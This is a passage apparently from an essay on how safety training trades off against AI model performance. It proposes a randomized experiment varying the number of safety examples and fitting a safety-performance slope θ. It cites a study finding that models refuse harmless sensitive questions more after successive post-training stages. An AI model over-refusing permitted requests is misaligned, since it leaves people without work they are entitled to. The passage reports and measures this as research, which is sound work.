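I don't think modellers should average these measurements into one θ, because they concern different faults, and how a model is trained seems to matter more than its size. For example, *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often 17 models refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. This gap had no detectable relationship with size, but in two families it grew with each successive stage of post-training. Developers also rarely disclose how much safety work each model size received, so "fixed effort" in these comparisons is partly an assumption.

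### An experiment that would identify the slope

The most direct evidence would come from training one model with several randomly assigned amounts of safety work. No developer appears to have published such an experiment for a leading model. It could go as follows:

1. The developer takes one helpful-only model and one safety method, and picks five doses, say 0, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 safety examples.
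2. It assigns training runs to the doses at random, with many runs at each dose.
3. It runs each dose in two versions. One adds the safety examples to a fixed amount of general training, which measures the gross effect. The other swaps them for general training that takes the same compute, which measures the net effect.
4. Before the first run, it publishes the tests and their weights. The weights come from records of what customers use the model for, with a second set for work that speeds up AI research.
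5. It reports every step separately: the change in the weighted score per added example, the change in safety, and the change in refusals of harmless requests. Runs that miss the safety target stay in the results.

The third step fixes a weakness in work such as *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, which measured the effect of the mixture of general and safety data but not the effect of the amount of safety data.

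The developer needs many runs because the steps are small. If the weighted score has a standard deviation of 1 point across identical runs, and a step truly lowers it by half a point, the developer needs about 32 runs at each dose for the loss to be twice its standard error. With the two versions sharing the zero dose, the total is 288 runs. That is practical for small models. Canale's main set of 67 runs, on models up to 72B, took 68 hours of chip time, because each run trained only a small set of added parameters. Full training of a leading model would take far more computing time, so a developer would probably settle for fewer runs and fit a single slope across neighbouring doses.

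Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would supply θ as well. The researcher would then have the odds of safety for many combinations of safety compute and performance, and could fit

ln s = ln A + α·ln X_s − θ·ln p

and check whether θ stays the same from one size to the next. The safety tests would have to keep up with the models. Canale warns that a fixed set of attacks may find a shrinking share of a stronger model's faults, which would make θ look too low, and suggests planting known faults at every size to see how many the tests catch.

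Safeguards on a finished product need a different study design. A developer could randomly assign customers' sessions to a slightly stricter or slightly looser classifier, provided it considered both safe enough, and compare how much useful work people got done. The effect of a pause is harder to measure because a company has only one schedule and can't randomly delay itself. The best available evidence would be a developer's forecast of its models' scores, recorded before the pause and published afterwards alongside the actual scores.
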